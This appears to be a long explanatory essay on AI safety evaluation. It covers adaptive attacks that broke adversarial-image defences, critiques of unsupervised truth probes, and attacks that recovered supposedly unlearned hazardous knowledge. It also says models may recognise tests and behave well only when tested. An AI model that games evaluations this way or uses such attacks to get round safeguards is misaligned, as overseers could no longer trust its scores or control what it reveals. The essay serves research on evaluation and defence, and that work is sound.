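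The inner part finds the permitted change δ to each training image that most increases the loss, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the altered images.

Suppose a second toy classifier uses s = x₁ − 0.4, which also gives the bird a score of 0.1. With the common loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), both classifiers have a loss of 0.64 on the original picture, so ordinary training favors neither. But an attacker can lower the second classifier's score by at most 0.03. The worst-case losses are 0.74 for the first classifier and 0.66 for the second, so adversarial training favors the second.

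The proxy is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Finding the worst permitted change to an image exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for every network. Researchers have to approximate it with attacks, and if an attack is weak, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

### Attack and repair

Most early defences had been tested only against weak attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them. They had also devised an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. The attack maximises L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖, where L is the model's loss on the changed image x′ given the correct label y, and the second term penalises the size of the change from the original image x. It searches for the value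 of λ that gives the smallest successful change.

These defences had not been tested against an *adaptive attack*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. The paper found that seven of the nine defences it examined had looked strong because they made the gradient useless to an attacker, without making the model much more robust.

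The toy classifier could do this by rounding every pixel to two decimal places before computing s. A very small change to a pixel then usually doesn't change s, so the gradient is zero and the one-step attack has no direction to follow. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there and make the same changes as before. The classifier rounds the altered pixels to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.27, computes a score of −0.08, and still outputs "bicycle". If a defence behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

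Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more of their new defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from the three leading machine learning conferences to illustrate different ideas, and got past all of them.

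Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack designed for a different defence. Tramèr's team instead read each paper and its code, worked out which part of the defence mattered, and wrote a simpler attack aimed at that part. Where gradients were unhelpful, they sometimes used attacks that need only the model's outputs. Most of the defences added no robustness, and many that had been combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

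*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because attackers choose their targets and the same study found 1,652 papers that might be about defences. But Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had selected, so they didn't get thirteen failures out of thirteen by leaving out defences that held.

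Most defences never received this much attention. Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code from 211 papers and got only 46 to work. The failures were often due to outdated software or missing instructions. They also tested whether AI agents could break the defences. The best agent broke 21% of the real defences, while another broke 75% of simplified ones written for teaching. Those agents ran on models available by early 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

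Checking became easier in 2020, when Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its variety and its automatic checks on whether each attack has run for long enough. A defence's inventors can no longer get a good score by choosing a weak attack or tuning it badly. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) used AutoAttack in more than 120 evaluations, and almost all the robustness figures were lower than those researchers had originally published.

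Someone can design a defence that resists the four attacks in AutoAttack but might not resist others. The leaderboard's organisers therefore invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks as well. Tramèr and colleagues thought adaptive attacks could not be automated, since no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they studied. AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

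The scores that hold up under this checking have risen slowly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists leaderboard entries from 2020 and 2021 with robust accuracies of 65.87% and 66.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 models on the same leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The best had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it still mislabels about a quarter of the images under attacks within the limit of 8/255. It scores 93.6% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model scores 99.5%.

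### Who would make only tiny changes?

While others argued about which defences obeyed the rule, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers obeyed it, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Well over fifty papers had used roughly the same rules, under which an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly, and they often cited security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that faced this threat and could not find a convincing one.

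A common example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. But someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign down or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match is a more realistic attacker. This person has to get the video past an automatic copyright filter without ruining the match for the audience. People do this, sometimes by filming a television screen. The viewers know what they are watching and don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a large border, so the stream doesn't need to look identical to the original.

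Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by five such constraints:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that people can't tell it from the original | No convincing one in 2018 |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | The pay-per-view stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
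| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The usual rule doesn't even fit the first row well, because it excludes some changes that people wouldn't see. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes many pixel values by far more than the limit of 8.

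Gilmer and colleagues also described an attack in which someone submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they increase errors on ordinary images. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated the effect of then reusing the mistake. A classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after about 50 attempts on average. An attacker with 10,000 attempts can submit that same image for the rest, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%. Robust accuracy does not measure this because it averages over random starting images, whereas a real attacker may be able to choose one.

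Whether the lost accuracy is worth it depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose a share p of all images come from an attacker who stays within the 8/255 limit and always fools the best ordinary model. That model's overall accuracy is then 99.5(1 − p), and the most robust model's is 93.6(1 − p) + 75.28p. The two are equal when p is about 7%. Below that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall, though a mistake under attack may do much more harm than an ordinary one. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, recommended this kind of comparison. In that paper, he disagreed with his co-authors' emphasis on the total number of possible errors and argued that how easily an attacker could find and repeat them mattered more.

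### Breaking the rules instead of the defence

Gilmer and colleagues then ran an experiment with handwritten digits. The best defence for these images came from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It was a clear success as measured by later attacks, since nobody had broken it within its distance limit despite many attempts.

Without the limit, an attack that changed only the background and left every digit easy to read reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Even a crude attack that drew a line across the image at a random angle succeeded in a median of six attempts, without using any information about the model's parameters or training data.

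An adaptive attack that stays within a distance limit of 8/255 tests the proxy. It can show that a claimed robust accuracy of 60% is really 10%, but not whether a real 60% would make anything safer, because it assumes the limit that needs justifying. The background attack tested the link between the proxy and real safety by keeping the digit readable, which a real attacker would care about, and dropping the distance limit. The defence's inventors had never claimed that it would survive such an attack, so the experiment didn't refute their result. It did show that the result was little evidence of safety against the pay-per-view kind of attacker.

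Most of the effort in this field went into the first kind of attack. This was good work, and without it the leaderboards would have been full of false scores. But scores can become more accurate without being more relevant, and ten years of increasingly careful attacks within the limit could not have shown what was revealed by drawing a few lines across a digit.

Brown and colleagues, including Christiano, Carlini and Goodfellow, tried to build a contest around the wider problem. Defenders would submit models that sorted pictures into birds and bicycles and could abstain when unsure. Attackers would have full access to the models and could submit any picture, as long as all the human judges agreed on what it showed. A single confident mistake would defeat a model. The first model to go undefeated for 90 days would win half the prize money.

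Models had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, which stopped them from abstaining all the time. The organisers planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks and would open the full contest once researchers could reliably beat those. This proxy was much closer to the original worry, but it was slower and more expensive because people had to judge each attack. Progress would also have been hard to see, since a model that made one mistake lost just like a model that made a thousand, whereas the small-change rule gave every new method a score to two decimal places.

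### What the exact rule was good for

There was good reason to study robustness to small image changes, because it is necessary, though not sufficient, for security. An attacker who may alter an image in any way that keeps its content can also make small changes, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against this stronger attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* and add that the problem was hard enough to drive research.

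A successful attack within the limit shows that a model isn't secure against anyone who can make such changes, but a failed attack shows very little about security. Since the attackers nearly always succeeded, much of what the field learned came from the more informative result.

Researchers also learned to recognise bad evaluations. An attack given more computing time should do at least as well as before. If there is no limit on how much an image can change, the attacker should always succeed, because they can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A defence that still seems to hold has probably just made that attack method fail. An attacker who knows everything about a model can do anything that an attacker who knows nothing can do, so a model that looks safer against the better-informed attacker has not been tested properly.

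These checks were possible because everyone agreed on exactly what counted as success, but researchers still wasted a lot of effort. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that later evaluations showed most of the improvised defences were flawed, often by using attacks that already existed when the defences came out. They blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers. Mathematical proofs of robustness avoided the problem of weak attacks, but most of these methods could not handle large datasets or needed far more computing power.

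The missing security scenario eventually appeared. Many people now ask AI assistants whether a photograph is real or what a product is, and assume the assistant sees what they see. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, exploited this assumption with subtle image changes, in most cases within 8/255. In one test, they altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events and asked six commercial and open models whether the events were real. The models called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of trials, depending on the model.

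Here the change has to be hard to notice, because a user who sees something odd may stop trusting the answer. Gilmer and colleagues had said such a case might emerge, so it doesn't show they were wrong about 2018. But it weakens the argument that the research had no practical purpose. The problem existed years before the products that made it matter, but unfortunately the attacks did too. Zhang and colleagues needed only basic methods that researchers had known for about a decade.

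Research on robustness to small image changes drifted from the goal of protecting real systems. Researchers spent years raising robust accuracy on small photographs without evidence that this made real systems harder to attack. But the work was scientifically fruitful, because it established how to test a defence and identified a weakness that current models still have.

### Successors with vaguer rules

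Rando and colleagues (ICML 2026) consider even the problem of small image changes largely unsolved. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) agree in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, and partly blame faulty evaluations. Rando and colleagues expect research on attacks against language models to go worse, because its problems are harder to define, solve and measure.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but an attack on a language model usually succeeds if the answer is harmful, and nobody has an exact definition of harm. Researchers often have a second model judge the answers, but that model makes mistakes and someone can attack it too. There is also no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit, since any text might be an attack. Other problems have lost definitions they once had. Machine unlearning, for example, used to mean removing the influence of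 particular training examples and now often means removing a whole topic.

Text also makes it harder to search for attacks automatically. Gradients are less useful because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks by hand than automated methods do. This undermines one of the most useful checks from the image work. If an attack without limits fails against an image classifier, researchers know that something is wrong with the test, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that the same failure against a language model may only mean that the attack is too weak. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which can make it impossible to repeat an experiment.

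Rando and colleagues devote a section to opposing views. Some researchers think the new problems look harder only because the field is finally working on the real ones. In their view, small image changes were always a simplification, and researchers could have invented similar limits for language models but mostly chose not to. That choice is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for, but it leaves the field without a shared way to tell whether a defence has improved.

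Others expect language models to be easier to protect in one respect, because a chatbot could always refuse to give instructions for explosives, whereas an image classifier has to label some pictures "cat" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

A third group would settle for making failures rare by surrounding the model with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but they object that outsiders can't properly test a complicated system whose details are secret, so its weaknesses may stay hidden until somebody exploits them.

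Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues allow that this may be true for typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the most determined attackers. The original worry about systems that work well on average therefore remains, and it matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack can then do more damage.

They advise separating two kinds of research. A paper that demonstrates a real danger can be valuable even without measuring it precisely. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should choose a narrow problem with exact rules, as the image researchers did. They doubt that a field that can't make progress on such problems will make progress on vaguer ones. This seems right about measurement, but the handwritten digits show the risk of relying on exact rules alone, since the first people to try attacks outside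 the limit beat the model that nobody could beat within it.

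## Attacks that tested the link: truth probes and machine unlearning

Most attacks on image defences showed that the reported scores were too high. The scores for truth probes and machine unlearning were mostly accurate, but critics showed that those scores did not mean what researchers had hoped.

### Searching for what a model holds true

A language model can give a false answer even when its activations contain the right one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* describes how ordinary training could cause this. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on people's ratings may make errors the raters can't catch. An agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying, might lie in ways that are hard to detect while its activations still represent the truth.

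Collin Burns, who later led the first work on weak-to-strong training, and three colleagues wanted a probe that could read the right answer from a model's activations. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but people can't label claims they can't judge, which are the ones they most need help with. Burns's team therefore used a logical property of truth that requires no labels: a statement and its negation can't both be true.

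Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

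(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one probability is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the second is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives both statements 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives both 0.9 has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81, or 1.45. The loss is zero if "Yes" gets 1 and "No" gets 0, but it is also zero if those values are swapped, which would mean that cats are not mammals. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

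The proxy was accuracy on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Averaged over five models, the probe got 71.2% right, compared with 67.2% when the researchers took the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%. (The researchers left a sixth model out of the average because it had already trained on most of the datasets.)

One experiment came closer to the original failure. The researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The gap could mean that the model still represented correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones, but Burns's team noted in a footnote that models behaved much the same when the earlier answers were correct, so the extra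 text may have hurt accuracy just by being unfamiliar. They also said they had not tested the probe on models that lie, because they knew of no existing way to do so.

The link therefore depended mostly on an argument by Burns's team that few features of a model other than truth were likely to be consistent in this way, so a consistent, accurate probe had probably found the model's representation of truth.

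### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also satisfy this kind of consistency. Suppose someone adds the word "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the other half. A probe could assign 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question. The loss is (1 − 1)² + 0² for the first group and (0 − 0)² + 0² for the second, so it is zero for every question even though the probe ignores their content. The same construction works for any feature that divides the questions into two groups.

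A second theorem shows that one can take any probe, reverse its answers on any chosen set of questions, and leave the loss unchanged. Reversing the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which fit together exactly as well. (This requires a small correction to the original loss, which favoured low probabilities for no good reason.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar's team, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The team trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many identified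 the added word perfectly.

The bananas were artificial, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also pointed out that the probes would produce the same results if they detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, so they might not have represented her opinion at all.

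In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who classifies texts by topic but always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her answer for the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while performing relatively well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly classified the company texts correctly despite this prompt.

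Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations did contain the right answer. But an unlabelled search tended to find the most prominent feature. In an ordinary set of questions that is often the right answer, which is why good accuracy had been weak evidence for the link. There was a hint of this in the original paper, where Burns's team also tested a method with no consistency term. It used the direction in which the pairs of activations differed most, and its accuracy was 70.1%, almost as good as the full method. They took this as a sign that truth is easy to find in a model, but it also suggests that the consistency term added little to the accuracy.

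Burns had suggested that if a model has only a few truth-like features, people could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that there would be so few. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and a set of beliefs can be consistent without being the model's own. If so, adding more rules of logic to the loss would rule out features that track an irrelevant word such as "banana", but not those that track the opinions of a character such as Alice. They offered this as a conjecture about future methods, since they could test only existing ones.

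*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method. The original normalisation removes one prominent feature, the difference between "Yes" and "No" endings, but the next most prominent feature may not be truth. Cluster-norm groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which should also remove differences such as "banana" versus "shed". This helps with distractions that split the data into visible groups, but it doesn't help distinguish a model's knowledge from somebody else's.

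By 2026, researchers still wanted to use activations to find information missing from a model's output, but they had better ways to check the results. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also need no labels for truth, but the company tested them on a deliberately misaligned model, so it knew what they should reveal. Probes trained with labels, such as DeepMind's probe for harmful requests, avoid finding the wrong feature, but only where people can supply correct labels, which excludes the claims beyond human judgement that Burns's team had in mind.

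Research on truth probes was scientifically fruitful, although searching for consistency did not produce a working lie detector. Any current tool meant to read a model's beliefs could also pick up a distraction, such as Alice's opinion, instead. Planting a distraction is an easy way to test for this.

### Lower scores on a dangerous subject

Machine unlearning addresses the opposite worry, that a model's output will reveal information it learned in training. Models trained on a large share of the internet learn facts that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers train them to refuse requests for these facts, but jailbreaks can get around the refusals. Unlearning aims to remove the facts from the model so that a jailbreak can't extract them.

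Rando and colleagues describe an exact test for removing one person's data, which is that the resulting model should be indistinguishable from one that never trained on it. There is no such test for removing a whole subject, because the relevant facts are scattered over many documents and overlap with harmless biology or programming.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turned the problem into a pair of scores. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The experts could not publish truly dangerous questions, so they wrote about knowledge that is close to it or leads towards it. A good unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score without lowering its scores on general tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

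The paper also introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on ordinary text:

L = E‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · E‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

The first average is over words t in a collection of dangerous documents, and the second is over words from Wikipedia. M(t) is the list of activations at one layer of the model being trained, and M₀(t) is the same list in the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets the target size of the new activations, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary text.

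In an invented example with two activations, a dangerous word produces (3, 4) in the original model. If u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 10, the target is (8, 6), so the loss starts at (8 − 3)² + (6 − 4)² = 29. Training moves the activations towards the target, and the later layers then receive activations they can't use. If the activations for a Wikipedia word move from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the loss increases by α, so a large α keeps them where they were.

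The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by seven points. But RMU was less precise than one would infer from its overall MMLU score, because it also removed much of the models' introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

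Li and colleagues tested the link in three ways. The unlearned model's scores fell on the public questions and also on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Linear probes on its activations recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps failed on the unlearned model after 2,500, though they tried it on only two prompts. They concluded from the probes that RMU did more than hide the knowledge, but later in the paper they wrote that it changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

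### Hidden or removed?

The second description was closer to the truth. Six months after the first version of the WMDP paper, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that they had recovered most of the supposedly unlearned capabilities, including from models treated with RMU. They questioned whether unlearning had any real advantage over training a model to refuse.

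One could object that such an attack merely teaches the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their evaluation to rule this out. They started from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had really removed that date, the model's weights afterwards would be no different, apart from chance, than if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols,

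I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original model's weights, U is the unlearning method and Y is the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can directly calculate how much of the information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it from questions whose answers the model could not have guessed or learned during the evaluation. Any correct answers beyond chance had to come from information still in the weights. They recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tested that left the model's other knowledge mostly intact.

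The 88% figure overstates the recovery, because a model with no knowledge still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If a model scored 60% before unlearning, recovering 88% of that accuracy brings it to about 53%. The model was 35 points above chance before unlearning and is 28 points above it after the recovery, so about four-fifths of the measurable knowledge has come back. Even so, unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

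Deeb and Roger also explain that the earlier probes found so little because linear probes read activations, which RMU had scrambled, but the information was still in the weights. They also found that unlearning looks more robust when researchers first teach a model new facts and then remove them, as some evaluations do. Those evaluations may therefore overestimate how well the methods work on what a model learned in its original training.

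The low WMDP scores were real, but these results broke the link between a low score and a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues had written that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is sensible for a model nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one trained to do badly on the subject, because such training can lower the score by suppressing answers without removing the knowledge.

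Li and colleagues can fairly reply that they had excluded one important attack, relearning, in which outsiders train the model further. They had in mind companies that keep a model's weights private and can apply unlearning just before release, so outsiders never get to do this. They acknowledged that their method did not address relearning in models with public weights. But Łucki and colleagues also got some jailbreaks to work that had failed in earlier tests, and a model with private weights still has to withstand jailbreaks.

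*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) concluded from the evidence that methods based on further training typically mask capabilities. Many researchers kept using the old score anyway. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates thirteen unlearning methods, observes that the methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) presented a new method as better than RMU because it produced lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores. One of its two test models was Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had used more than two years earlier.

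### Leaving the knowledge out of training

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, developers can try filtering it out of the training data instead. Deeb and Roger had called this impractical because it means searching an enormous collection of text and then training the model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It first keeps every document that contains fewer than two words from a list of suspicious terms, which clears more than 90% of the text. A small classifier then identifies what to remove from the rest.

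The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on dangerous biology. The researchers then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles showed an even clearer difference. It quickly undid a leading safeguard applied after training, which also works by scrambling activations, but did not bring back the dangerous knowledge in filtered models. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since harmless text can expose hidden knowledge but can't supply knowledge that a model never had.

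O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They therefore built two stricter tests. The first keeps only the questions that three other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. The second scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare them. Filtered models did no better than chance on the second test.

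This makes RMU's results look odd in hindsight. A model that had lost its dangerous knowledge but kept its test-taking skill might be expected to score between 25% and 46%, and Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU. The model may never have used answer length, so we can't conclude anything from that score alone. Still, the lowest score isn't necessarily the best sign of ignorance, because a model can get there by losing the ability to handle the questions at all.

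Filtering has limits too. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, as an AI agent might use a passage it found with a search engine. Adding the older safeguard helped, but no combination held up when further training and supplied passages were combined. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this failed and sometimes raised the models' scores. The experiments used fairly small models and factual questions, which fall far short of testing whether a model can help someone carry out an attack.

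The Beijing company Moonshot used filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it could not rely on monitoring users. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, the company removed cybersecurity-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, and a version without these measures scored 90.5%.

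The model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it could do most of what the company wanted to prevent. Moonshot reported that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so general progress had increased hacking ability more than filtering reduced it.

The difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from the kind of knowledge involved. A model can't work out an obscure fact about a virus that it was never taught, but finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding the program, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at coding. The company's stated aim was also modest. It did not want to publish weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. Still, Moonshot's test comes much closer to the original failure than WMDP does, because it measures whether a model can carry out an attack, and the result clearly showed how little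 the safeguard had achieved.

Much of the work on machine unlearning drifted, because researchers kept lowering a score after others had shown that a model could score low and still have the knowledge. But the WMDP project also produced materials that the research on filtering needed. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of suspicious terms from its collection of biology papers and adapted its questions for their tests.

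### How the two refutations compare

Both refutations came quickly. Burns's team published in December 2022, and Farquhar and colleagues cite a post from that month suggesting that a model might contain many features resembling truth. In March 2023, Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. The proof and the experiments with Alice followed in December, a year after the original paper. For unlearning, the first broad recovery of knowledge came only six months after the WMDP paper, and Roger's study with Deeb appeared a month later.

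Outsiders did most of the testing in both cases, though relations were friendly. Burns commented on a draft of the paper that refuted the method. By then Burns was already working on weak-to-strong training, which appeared in the same month as that paper. The new project kept the assumption that a strong model already has the relevant knowledge, but used a weak model's labels instead of logical consistency. The criticism may have contributed to this change, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

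Some of the WMDP researchers also changed course. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa, one of the paper's many co-authors, led a project to build models that keep their safeguards when someone trains them further, the problem the WMDP paper had set aside. In later tests, this method also struggled against further training and damaged the model's other abilities.

The refutations affected other researchers differently, perhaps because they differed in scope. A proof about the consistency loss applies to every probe trained with it, so better tuning can't restore the argument for the method. The attacks on unlearning applied only to the methods tested, so the inventors of a new method can still hope that theirs is the exception. Reporting a lower WMDP score is also much easier than seriously trying to bring the knowledge back.

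## When a benchmark is nearly solved: truthfulness tests and alignment scores

A low WMDP score could mean that a model lacked dangerous knowledge or that training had hidden it. A very good score on any safety test can be just as ambiguous. This matters most when scores are nearly perfect, because developers are then most tempted to call the problem solved.

A near-perfect score can have three causes. Developers may have fixed the original failure. The test may have measured something else, such as general knowledge, that improved for other reasons. Or models may have learned to recognise the test and behave well only when tested. The score alone can't distinguish these causes, so researchers need other evidence.

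| Cause | How to check for it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is fixed | Look for the same failure with new questions, in another format or in ordinary use | Models still do well |
| The test measured something else | Hide information that an honest attempt needs, or compare scores with general ability | Models do well without the information, or scores closely follow ability |
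| Models recognise the test | Make the test harder to recognise, or make the model less aware of being tested | Models behave worse |

Benchmark scores can rise for several reasons at once. On the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, the rise seems to come partly from real improvement and partly from greater knowledge.

### Questions that larger models got wrong

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to test for what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. When they asked the smallest version of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered only that you smash a mirror. The largest version predicted seven years of bad luck. As a model learns its training text better, it should get better at multiplication but might repeat superstitions more often.

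TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did so 58% of the time.

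With the ordinary prompt, truthfulness fell steadily as GPT-3 grew:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column shows that the famous result, "larger models are less truthful", is incomplete. The smallest model was often truthful only because it said little, and the largest model gave a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative. But the share of answers that were informative and false, which can mislead people, also rose from 58.5% to 79.4%, so the worry about larger models was justified.

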